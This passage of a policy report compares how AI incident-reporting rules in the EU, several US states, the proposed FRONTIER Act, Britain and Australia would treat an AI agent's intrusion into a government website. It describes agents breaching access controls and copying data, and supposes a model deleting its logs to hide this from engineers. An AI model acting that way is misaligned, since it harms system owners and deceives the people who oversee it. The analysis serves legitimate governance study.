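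The Productivity Commission earlier objected that mandatory rules would discourage innovation where existing laws were enough. That objection is harder to defend after the Medicare incident, in which OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell an Australian agency about a weakness in its own server. The government has had to propose a new duty to prevent a repeat. The objection still applies to duties that are broader than the problem. A requirement to report break-ins promptly is a small burden for an honest developer, but developers could spend a great deal on legal advice before the meaning of an open-ended duty to manage "serious risks" became clear.

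Monitoring could lead to a dispute like the one over encryption, because detecting misuse or misaligned behaviour can require developers to read customers' conversations. A duty to monitor internal test agents raises few privacy concerns, because no customer is involved. If the standards also require monitoring of public products, they will need limits on what a company may read, how long it may keep the records and when it may pass them to the government.

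### Enforcing duties on foreign developers

The developers Australia most wants to regulate train their models in the United States or China. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was not an Australian product, and the evidence was on OpenAI's systems. The plan partly addresses this difficulty by attaching the duties to companies that operate in Australia. Britain's proposed power would reach foreign developers through the essential services that use their models, so there could be a dispute over whether it covered an unreleased agent. Australia's plan might cover such an agent if its developer sold other products in the country.

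The eSafety Commissioner's disputes with Elon Musk's company X indicate what an Australian regulator can obtain from a foreign firm. In 2023 she fined X A$610,500 for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material. X argued that the company she had questioned, Twitter, no longer existed after a merger. The courts rejected this argument, but X's final appeal in the Federal Court failed only in July 2025. In 2024 she ordered X to remove videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked them for users in Australia but not elsewhere. A judge declined to extend a temporary order for their worldwide removal, and the Commissioner dropped the case.

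An AI regulator would probably have a similar experience. It could require a report about an attack on an Australian server, or penalise a company for selling a model in Australia without an evaluation. An order to redesign a test environment in California would be much harder to enforce, even though the Medicare incident began there.

Financial penalties give the regulator some influence. If Parliament adopted the Online Safety Act's maximum of A$49.5 million, a developer that saved A$20 million by skipping a duty would lose money on average whenever the chance of the full penalty was above about 40 percent. However, a developer can avoid both the duty and the penalty by leaving the market. In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week to protest a proposed law that would make it pay publishers. Facebook won amendments to the bill, but it then restored the news and the law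 passed.

Whether a developer would leave Australia depends on what the country requires beyond the rules the developer already follows. Suppose a company earns A$200 million a year in profit from Australian customers. If it already publishes a framework in California and sends incident reports to the EU's AI Office, similar Australian duties might add A$5 million in costs, and the company would stay. It might leave over a criminal offence that no other country has, because executives may give a small chance of prosecution more weight than its expected effect on profit.

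The rapid review proposes addressing this by getting more developers to invest in Australia. In December 2025 OpenAI signed a preliminary agreement with the Australian company NEXTDC to plan a large data centre in Sydney. A developer with buildings, staff and contracts in the country has more to lose there than one that sells subscriptions from abroad. But investment also gives developers leverage over a government that has promised jobs from a data centre. The government also faces pressure from the Trump administration, which has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules it considers unfair to American companies.

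Australia can also share the work of testing with Britain. In *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, the ministers Ayres and Charlton announced an agreement between the Australian AI Safety Institute and its larger British counterpart. If the regulator accepted a British evaluation, a developer would not have to repeat it for a smaller market, and Australia would need fewer specialists. But the British institute lost its access for 17 days in September after a request from the White House, and an Australian regulator that relied on its results would have had to wait too.

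## One incident under each framework

The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal is a useful test for the other frameworks because developers have had several failures of this kind, while most reporting rules are written for worse incidents. A simplified version of the break-in, with fixed dates, shows what each framework would require.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue is testing an unreleased model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. On 1 March 2027, during an ordinary research task, the model gets past the access controls of a government website and copies unpublished data. Nobody is hurt and the site keeps working. The developer finds the intrusion in its logs on 31 March. It has signed both the EU's code of practice and the White House accord, and it sells earlier models in every country concerned. In each case, the website belongs to the government whose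 rules are being discussed.

### Which definitions cover the intrusion

Under the EU's code, the developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, in this case by 5 April. The code gives cyberattacks as an example, which suggests that the intrusion counts. But the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's text, does not define a serious breach. A developer whose model had copied a few unpublished tables could argue that the breach was minor. It could also cite the doubts about whether the AI Act covers cybersecurity breaches and testing before release. These arguments would be weaker if the data included personal records, because the Act's definition covers breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.

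California's definition of catastrophic risk covers this kind of conduct, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, but the incident falls far below the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. Data can count as property, since the statute covers "tangible or intangible property", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, but copying some unpublished health statistics would come nowhere near $1 billion in damage. The state's reporting form has to ask whether an incident involved internal use, so legislators evidently expected some reports from inside companies, but this incident would not lead to one.

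If the model had also deleted its activity logs to hide the intrusion from engineers, California's provision on deception might apply, and the report would then be due on 15 April. The provision would apply only if the developer judged that the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions, so the intrusion would very probably go unreported there too. Their shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the definition. CSIS found that all the current American state bills it compared define catastrophic risk by large numbers of casualties or very high economic losses.

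The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would probably cover the case, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model, with or without an injury. The developer would have to report by 3 April. However, the bill defines 22 terms but not "loss of control". The developer could argue that it never lost control, since the model was working on an assigned task and engineers could have stopped it at any time. That argument is weak because the company took 30 days to notice the incident, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a one-sentence definition.

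A reporting duty also starts only after a model escapes. After the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for the bill to include language on containing models, as Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The White House accord describes the event more plainly than any of the laws, because its signatories promised to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. The developer would have broken that promise, but the accord would not require it to tell anyone outside the company. The plans for a FINRA-style body focus on tests before release, and this model was not ready for release. Britain's proposed clause applies through the essential services that use a developer's models and may not cover a test model. Australia proposed its duties after an almost identical break-in, so the final definition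 will probably cover this one.

The table assumes that Congress had passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act and that the Act's reporting system was running. Computer-crime and data-protection laws could also apply.

| Framework and status | Is the intrusion reportable? | To whom, and by when? | Who may inspect? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary, under a binding Act) | Yes, if the breach is "serious", though the Act may not cover it | AI Office, 5 April | AI Office and experts it appoints | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, here $600 million |
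| California (law) | No, unless the model deceived its developer | Nobody. With deception: Office of Emergency Services, 15 April | No inspection power in SB 53 | None for silence; $1 million if the developer broke its own framework |
| New York (law from January 2027) | Very probably not, with the same exception | Nobody. With deception: Department of Financial Services, 3 April | No outside audit | None for silence; $1 million for breaking its framework, $3 million for a repeat |
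| Illinois (law from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Very probably not, with the same exception | Nobody. With deception: emergency agency and Attorney General, 3 April | A private auditor, from 2028 | None for silence; framework penalties start in 2028 |
| White House accord (pledge) | No duty to report outside the company | The company's own board committee, no date | An auditor the company hires | None |
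| FINRA-style body (proposal) | Not specified | Not specified | The body, before release | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Yes, if it is a "loss of control" | Under Secretary of Commerce, 3 April | A licensed reviewer; the Under Secretary can order more assessments | $1 million for each day of delay |
| United Kingdom (proposed clause) | Unclear for a test model | Details left to later rules | The government, if the developer is covered | Sanctions, amount unclear |
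| Australia (announced plan) | Probably | The government, deadline undecided | A new regulator and independent evaluators | "Significant", amount undecided; criminal penalties under consideration |

Only the EU code and the FRONTIER Act set a fixed reporting deadline for the case as first described, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. A developer that had not signed the code would therefore have no fixed deadline, and would have to report under the AI Act's general duty only if the intrusion met the statutory definition.

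### What the definitions leave out

Harmless escapes can be frequent. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A definition of an incident that requires injury would exclude any of these events in which nobody was hurt. Even a broader definition might not have led to a report if only developers had a duty to report, because the Institute was running the tests itself.

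The EU code recognises near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but it sets no deadline for reporting them. Schwab and colleagues explain that the AI Office would learn of a near miss fastest through an update to the developer's safety framework or model report. The developer has to send an update only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. An unreleased model may not have a model report yet. If the developer decided that the intrusion was a near miss, the AI Office might not hear about it until the model's release, if at all.

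California's thresholds also apply to each incident separately. If the model copied data from 40 agencies in a month, none of the 40 intrusions would be reportable, although officials would learn more from the pattern than from any one of them. Gomez and colleagues compared California's law with the EU's AI Act and, according to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, found no mechanism for combining related incidents that are individually too small to report.

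California's law and the FRONTIER Act may not cover early versions of a model, because they define a frontier model as one "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer had given the model a research task after 6 × 10²⁵ operations of training, it could argue that the model was not yet a frontier model. On that reading, it would not have to report the escape even if someone had died. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it. Legislators could close this gap by extending the definition to any version from a training run that the developer expects to pass the threshold.

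In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a reporting system that instead starts from warning signs in models that developers use internally. Developers and outside testers would report security failures and signs such as a model avoiding oversight or acquiring resources. A government coordinator would pass each report to specialists who could prepare a response and look for the same weakness at other companies. Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot, because neither the Commerce Department's export control bureau nor CAISI has the power to require reports of AI incidents.

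The coordinator would rank reports partly by the damage a model could do, which Mehta estimates as

*C* × *A* × *R*

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. A model in a sealed test environment has an *R* close to zero, so it looks almost harmless however capable it is. Mehta therefore sets a minimum *R* for the most capable models. The invented case supports this choice, since the developer would have put *R* near zero on the morning of 1 March.

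### A smaller developer

Suppose instead that the model belongs to a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue and took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The government agency has lost the same data, but no American reporting duty applies. The model falls below the threshold in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, so the start-up would owe no report under them even if people had been hurt.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so its rules would presumably still apply. The maximum fine would be €15 million, well over a tenth of the start-up's annual revenue, because the cap is the higher of that amount and 3 percent of turnover. But the code allows smaller companies to be exempted from some reporting commitments, so the five-day deadline might not bind the start-up even if it had signed.

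The EU's coverage may also shrink. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. When they delivered the code, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to narrow the scope, for example by updating the threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to the American figure, the start-up would probably fall outside the EU's rules on systemic risk too, unless officials designated its model individually.

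Revenue matters as well as computing power. If the start-up's model had passed 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act would let officials fine it for hiding a critical incident, but California's law would not. The White House accord binds only its six signatories, whatever their size. A FINRA-style body would cover models based on their benchmark scores, and Britain would cover developers based on who uses their products, so either might cover the start-up. Australia has not settled its threshold.

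There is a good case for exempting small companies from an annual audit, which could cost them a large share of their budget. The case is much weaker for exempting them from notifying an agency that their model has been inside the agency's server. A short notice takes little effort to write, and the agency needs it just as much from a small company.

### A company that reports nothing

If the large developer's managers decided on 31 March to tell nobody about the incident, officials would have to learn of it from another source, because the reporting deadlines all start from what the developer knows.

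In Europe, the agency that ran the website could contact the AI Office if it noticed the intrusion. The code requires signatories to help users and other outsiders report incidents, including by telling them about any direct reporting channels. Signatories must also keep records of incidents for at least five years, so an investigator in 2030 should still find the evidence if the company met this requirement.

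California relies on employees to report problems, but SB 53's narrow definition of an incident weakens their protection. If the intrusion was not reportable and the company had followed its own framework, a safety engineer who told the Attorney General about it might have revealed neither a violation of SB 53 nor a catastrophic risk, in which case the law would not protect them. California's general whistleblower law could still protect the engineer, for example if they reasonably believed that the break-in violated a computer-crime statute, but they would need legal advice to know this.

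Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer of this size would have a licensed reviewer with access to its records. To keep the secret, managers would have to hide the logs or hope the reviewer never asked for them. The reviewer's access is the bill's main advantage over a duty that relies on the company alone. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might also find the logs, but only while checking whether the company had followed its own framework.

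A developer that had never looked at its logs would also report nothing, without lying. Even for an honest company, faster detection can matter more than a shorter deadline. In the invented case, halving the time to detection would save 15 days, while switching from California's deadline to New York's would save 12.

### What silence would cost

Whether the company gains financially by not reporting depends on whether *p* × *L* > *S*, where *S* is now the amount it saves by staying silent. Suppose a report would cost this developer $10 million in legal work, repairs and a delayed launch.

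The American state laws would not deter the developer from staying silent. Even if the intrusion were reportable and detection were certain, it would be $9 million better off after a $1 million fine than if it had reported, and $7 million better off after New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million makes reporting cheaper once the chance of detection passes about 1.7 percent. If the developer expected a fine of only a twentieth of the maximum, that chance would have to be above one in three. The accord adds no fine.

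The FRONTIER Act's daily fines grow with the delay. After 20 days, the possible fine is $20 million, and reporting on time would have been cheaper if the chance of detection was above one in two. After 100 days, that threshold falls to one in ten. The growing fine gives developers a strong reason to report at the start but little reason to report late. A developer that reports on day 100 could be fined $100 million. If it instead stays silent and expects a one-in-ten chance of being discovered after a year, when the fine could reach $365 million, its expected cost is only $36.5 million.

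The $1 million a day is a maximum, so the Attorney General could ask for less when a company comes forward. An explicit discount for late but voluntary reports would be more reliable. India's AI guidelines go further and propose a national incident database where reporting carries no threat of a penalty. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their survey that had left out a penalty on purpose. This approach should bring in more reports from companies that fear punishment, but it gives no new reason to report to a company that expects to lose customers.

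### Monitoring and reporting in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer, up to 30 July 2026. The sample includes the EU, Britain and Australia, but the search ended before the British and Australian proposals of that autumn. They found 382 relevant provisions on general-purpose AI, 22 percent of which were in binding law.

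Rules on prohibited uses and on monitoring were fairly common, with 183 provisions. Of these, 127 banned or restricted something, and the other 56 required monitoring or detection without a ban. More than half of the 127 did not specify how to detect a breach. Where they did, they most often relied on the regulated company to monitor itself, and only 14 percent named an outside monitor.

Incident reporting was much rarer. Twenty-seven provisions required or recommended it, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany were among the ten but are covered by EU law, so eight had no reporting duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 27 provisions, 19 set no consequence for failing to report and only six set a definite deadline. Only three had both a deadline and a consequence.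 Two were in EU law, and one was a Brazilian resolution on the use of generative AI in the courts.

Outside the EU, no developer in the sample had a binding duty in force to report a serious AI incident. The EU stands out partly because the survey's categories draw on the AI Act. The survey also counted only duties triggered by serious harm, so it would have missed a rule that applied only to near misses. It recorded what the texts required but not whether anyone complied.

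Ordinary cybersecurity rules may suit the hypothetical case better than AI rules do. India's cyber emergency team lists AI-assisted exploitation among the events that trigger an existing duty to notify it within six hours. But none of India's five reporting provisions applies to the company that built the model, so the agency running the website might still have to discover the intrusion itself.

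## How developers, critics and the public have responded

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all proposed new oversight of frontier AI, but they disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Meta rejects the idea of a review before release. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the five companies' main policy statements. With some detail added from the companies' own papers, the positions are:

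| Company | Testing before release | Who tests or checks | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory | The developer, with regular reviews by an independent evaluator | An agency or a court, under several possible designs |
| OpenAI | Compulsory, once the government can do it | CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | Nobody |
| Google | The developer attests that it followed its own safety framework | Audit firms, once a year | No general government power to block |
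| Microsoft | A condition of a licence | Outside testers, under the licensing scheme | A new regulator, by refusing the licence |
| Meta | None | Officials could look at partly trained models | Nobody |

Microsoft's position comes from a 2023 paper, so it may not reflect what the company would accept now. The other four companies published their positions in 2026.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) came out three weeks before Hassabis's proposal and also recommends an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision. Google wants three protections for companies during audits: auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to findings before the report was final, and the report would go confidentially to the regulator. The first protection could make audits much weaker, because an auditor limited to model cards and similar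 documents could not ask for the server logs that would show a monitoring system was off for a month. The audits may not be compulsory at first, since Walker (2026) calls them "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

Mark Zuckerberg wants developers to give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff while training continues. Officials might learn of a dangerous capability months earlier than from a test just before release, but they could not delay the model. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes his warning that a policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk.

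OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety once a federal framework is in place. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strict as the strongest measures in its own plan, and only for the functions Congress took over. Google wants the federal government to lead on national security but, as Pielemeier and colleagues read it, takes no explicit position on preemption.

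OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability. Anthropic goes further, saying that compliance with federal rules should not create even a presumption against liability under state law. Under Anthropic's approach, a victim could sue a developer even if it had passed every required check.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) starts from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, hire an auditor every year, report critical incidents, secure unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI would add two federal checks.

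CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response. Private organisations certified by CAISI would also assess developers periodically. Their first priorities would include models in internal use, monitoring inside the company and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had gone through a recognised evaluation.

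Fatima Faisal Khan examined the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology. She argues that the compulsory evaluation is closer to advice, because CAISI could not withhold permission to release a model. A developer could still lose customers if a bad result were published, but publication would not prevent a disaster if the developer released the model anyway.

The evaluation would also have a deadline, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. Models would therefore be most likely to reach the public untested when CAISI had many to evaluate. For example, if it had enough staff for two evaluations a month and four developers submitted models at once, two of those models could be released untested. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, which would protect developers from indefinite delay without letting them skip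 evaluation because the agency was overloaded.

Her other main worry is that Congress could preempt state laws before the federal replacement is ready. Preemption takes a single clause, whereas CAISI would need years to develop tests, certify assessors and hire staff. OpenAI does put the federal framework first, but a framework can be "in place" in law long before it works. If Congress preempted California's law on the day it passed the federal one, developers might spend several years with neither the state law nor a working federal system.

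The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" and "critical safety incident" undefined. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of what companies had to report. OpenAI's wording leaves another gap by asking companies to report incidents "involving deployed models". The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal 17 days after OpenAI published the blueprint was for internal use only, so OpenAI could have argued that its proposed rule did not cover the break-in.

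Developers could capture CAISI through its tests. CAISI would develop measures of AI self-improvement with the developers and rely partly on data they supplied. Khan thinks this influence could outlast the statute, since whoever designs the measure largely decides what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

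### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI published its own. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

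Every six months, a developer would publish a report on the risk from all its models, including internal models substantially riskier than its public ones. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, question staff and publish an opinion on whether the developer's conclusions were right. This review goes further than the audits in Illinois and in OpenAI's blueprint, which mainly check whether a developer complies with the rules and its own framework.

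Anthropic also addresses the problem of lenient reviewers, suggesting that government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Random assignment and payment from a common fund were two of the changes that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. But Anthropic offers these measures as options, so a legislature could adopt the rest of the plan without them.

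Anthropic's incident rule is weaker. It would give developers 15 days to report, five times as long as New York will allow, and would count loss of control only if it caused death or injury. The Medicare break-in would probably have gone unreported under this plan too. Unlike California's law, however, it would require developers to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt.

The framework sets out several ways to "block or deter" dangerous models. An agency could act if:

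- a required report or evaluation was missing
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests limits on these powers, such as making the agency go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The second limit would guard against officials who wanted to punish a company for political reasons. It would also mean that if the evaluator approved a model that government scientists thought dangerous, the scientists' view would not be enough to stop it.

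In July, Constantin reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted a body that could restrict access to models judged too dangerous. Anthropic's framework is consistent with this account, but OpenAI's blueprint states that CAISI would not have the power to block a release.

### Why a large developer might want regulation

A developer may want shared rules because it would fall behind its competitors if it alone were careful. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom", and calls on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Regulation could also reassure customers, replace several conflicting laws with one, or burden rivals more than the company that asked for it. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a developer with $20 billion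 in annual revenue, but 10 percent from one with $200 million.

These motives can coexist, and a company's statements do little to separate them. The details of its proposals are more informative:

| Motive | What the company would be expected to propose | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a race | Limits that bind the company itself, with real enforcement | Anthropic would let an agency or court stop releases; OpenAI would not |
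| Public trust | Findings that the public can read | Anthropic's evaluators and OpenAI's developers would publish findings; Google's audit reports would be confidential |
| Fewer conflicting laws | Early and broad preemption | OpenAI wants it once a federal framework exists; Anthropic sets strict conditions |
| Higher costs for rivals | Rules that cover small companies as well as large ones | Anthropic would exempt most small companies; OpenAI sets no threshold |

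The cost to small rivals therefore explains little of Anthropic's plan, which would exempt a company with $200 million in revenue unless it spent heavily on research. The argument applies more strongly to OpenAI's plan, whose audits and evaluations Khan compares to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would meet on reaching the frontier. Their effect on competition would depend on the point at which Congress required them and who paid for them.

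A leading company can also gain from a slowdown that applies equally to everyone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race but objects to letting the industry police itself. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's plan even though their companies were not in the lead, so protecting the leader cannot fully explain the support for it. A company that is behind may also welcome time to catch up.

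The best evidence would be a company's continued support for a rule after the rule had harmed its interests. Little such evidence exists yet, because few binding rules have been in force for long.

### The objections of smaller and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI systems for banks, telecoms firms and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published a day or so after Amodei's essay, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few large American companies writing them. He calls their request to relax competition rules a "cartel by any other name".

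Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC recognised three credit-rating agencies for use in its capital rules, but never published criteria for other firms to qualify. The agencies collected their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them.

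The first precedent is a good reason to be wary of private reviewers. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem by setting out what an applicant must show to get a licence, but the developer would still pay the reviewer. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises the same problem and would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards. The car makers' exemption is closer to what Gomez fears from a standards body run by large developers. Neither precedent is a strong argument against testing by a public agency, because an agency has no sales to protect.

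Cohere has its own interest here, since rules written by its largest competitors could favour how those companies build and sell models. But people who don't sell AI models share some of its concerns. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks.

Developers of open-weight models complain that many of the proposed duties assume a company can watch how people use its model and withdraw it, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. As Khan notes, OpenAI's reporting rule would in effect exempt these models, because their developers would rarely see an incident. Anthropic's most severe remedy, restricting access to a model already in use, would not work for open-weight models. A legislature that wanted equal protection from open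 and closed models would have to rely more on tests before release, which would delay open models most.

Meta, the largest company to argue against such delays, has a commercial reason to do so. TechCentral.ie observes that if the rules treated open models flexibly, Meta would be better placed against its Chinese competitors as well as against Anthropic and OpenAI. Zuckerberg's fear that a few organisations could control AI is a fair argument for open models, but a weaker one against testing them first.

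### What different groups would change

Safety groups mostly want government to have more power over developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants officials to examine developers directly, and AVERI wants outside auditors with deep access to confidential records. Some campaigners want to pause AI that improves itself or prohibit superintelligence. Lorica doubts that a pause could work without a clearer definition of self-improvement. For example, it is hard to say whether an engineer's use of an AI agent to improve a training program should count.

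Free-market groups want fewer authorities and narrower rules. Londono at the Cato Institute would replace state laws with a single federal one, and Bailey at the American Enterprise Institute prefers disclosure to detailed requirements. Lorica is also cautious about new regulation and would generally rely on existing laws for each industry, but he supports security standards for training, monitoring of agents and compulsory reports of serious incidents with internal models. The reporting duty he supports is wider than what either OpenAI or Anthropic proposed in June.

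Critics concerned with civil liberties and human rights object more to what the plans leave out. OpenAI's blueprint covers catastrophes but not privacy, discrimination or fraud. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* similarly criticizes Google for proposing a special regulator for frontier models while leaving most everyday harms to existing law. There is a practical case for this division, since a laboratory that tests for biological weapons is not the right body to investigate a biased hiring tool. The danger is that Congress will set up the frontier regulator and do nothing more about everyday harms.

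Pielemeier and colleagues want governance grounded in human rights, with clear responsibility and liability for harm. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want civil society and people affected by AI to have a say in the rules. Under either approach, people outside industry and government would help decide which risks matter, much as Ayres and Braithwaite intended with tripartism.

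Some safety measures could also threaten civil liberties. In a 2023 paper, Microsoft proposed requiring companies to know their customers and the content their systems produce. This could help catch someone planning an attack, but it could also make it difficult to use AI anonymously.

### What the public wants

Polls in the autumn of 2026 found strong support in the United States for regulating AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) wanted more.

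In a poll of American adults, most thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In another poll, half of voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

The wording of a poll question can make a large difference to the answers. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", and 76 percent chose safety, 12 percent chose innovation and 11 percent were not sure. The pollsters questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September and weighted the sample by characteristics such as age, education and 2024 vote. The margin of error was 4 points, far too small to explain the gap. But respondents gave up nothing by choosing safety, so the poll does not show how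 many people would accept a worse or more expensive product, or a later release, in exchange for safety.

People also give different answers about who should regulate AI. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. These findings are compatible because an agency could license or hire independent experts, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that a large majority would require developers to meet independent safety benchmarks. Support is harder to find for letting a company choose its own standards and reviewers, as the White House accord does.

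This support may not decide many elections. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want Congress and the president to prioritise AI, but still put it behind inflation and the economy. A politician can therefore disappoint most voters on AI without losing many votes, which gives well-funded organised groups more influence.

### Campaign money and lobbying

AI companies and their leaders have spent heavily on both sides of the debate over regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that began with more than $100 million in commitments. The group favours one national framework over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The following month Meta announced its own group to support friendly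 candidates in state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public support for regulation. OpenAI's blueprint calls the RAISE Act part of the foundation for federal law, but Brockman, the company's president, has helped fund a campaign against one of the act's sponsors. He gave the money personally, so it does not prove what OpenAI wants. Even so, a legislator deciding whether to write a similar bill would probably pay more attention to the campaign than to the blueprint.

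In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended creating an agency to license the most capable AI systems at a US Senate hearing. A month later, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022 as part of its lobbying on the draft AI Act. The company argued that GPT-3, its general-purpose model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, and asked for changes to the draft that would reduce its own obligations. The text that the European Parliament approved included some of these changes.

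OpenAI could consistently favour licences for very powerful future models and lighter rules for GPT-3, but it asked for licences in general terms and for lighter rules in a specific draft that was about to affect it. It had also changed its public position by 2026. The agency Altman proposed could have revoked a developer's licence, whereas CAISI could not block a release under the blueprint.

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic called for legal authority to block or deter dangerous models, but in October it circulated the draft bill that Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If he is right, Anthropic asked Congress in private for less than it had recommended in public. The FRONTIER Act was already before Congress with sponsors from both parties, which makes the weaker draft harder to justify as a reasonable compromise to win votes.

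Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic also disagreed with this decision, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Its objection is weaker evidence of inconsistency, because the framework calls for consistent treatment of developers and quick access to a court, and the improvised export order offered little of either.

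Under the framework, evaluators could publish their concerns freely as long as they protected confidential information. Byrne complains that Anthropic redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, which suggests that this exception might be broad. However, Lorica reports that Anthropic has begun to give researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, which no law required it to do.

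Meta has acted more consistently with its public statements. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Meta had not joined the voluntary pre-release tests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had accepted, although a spokesperson expected it to sign an agreement soon. In August, Zuckerberg published a manifesto opposing a fixed review process. Meta's consistency makes it easier to predict, but a company that supports pre-release tests in public and negotiates the details in private would still help a legislator who wants such tests more than Meta does.
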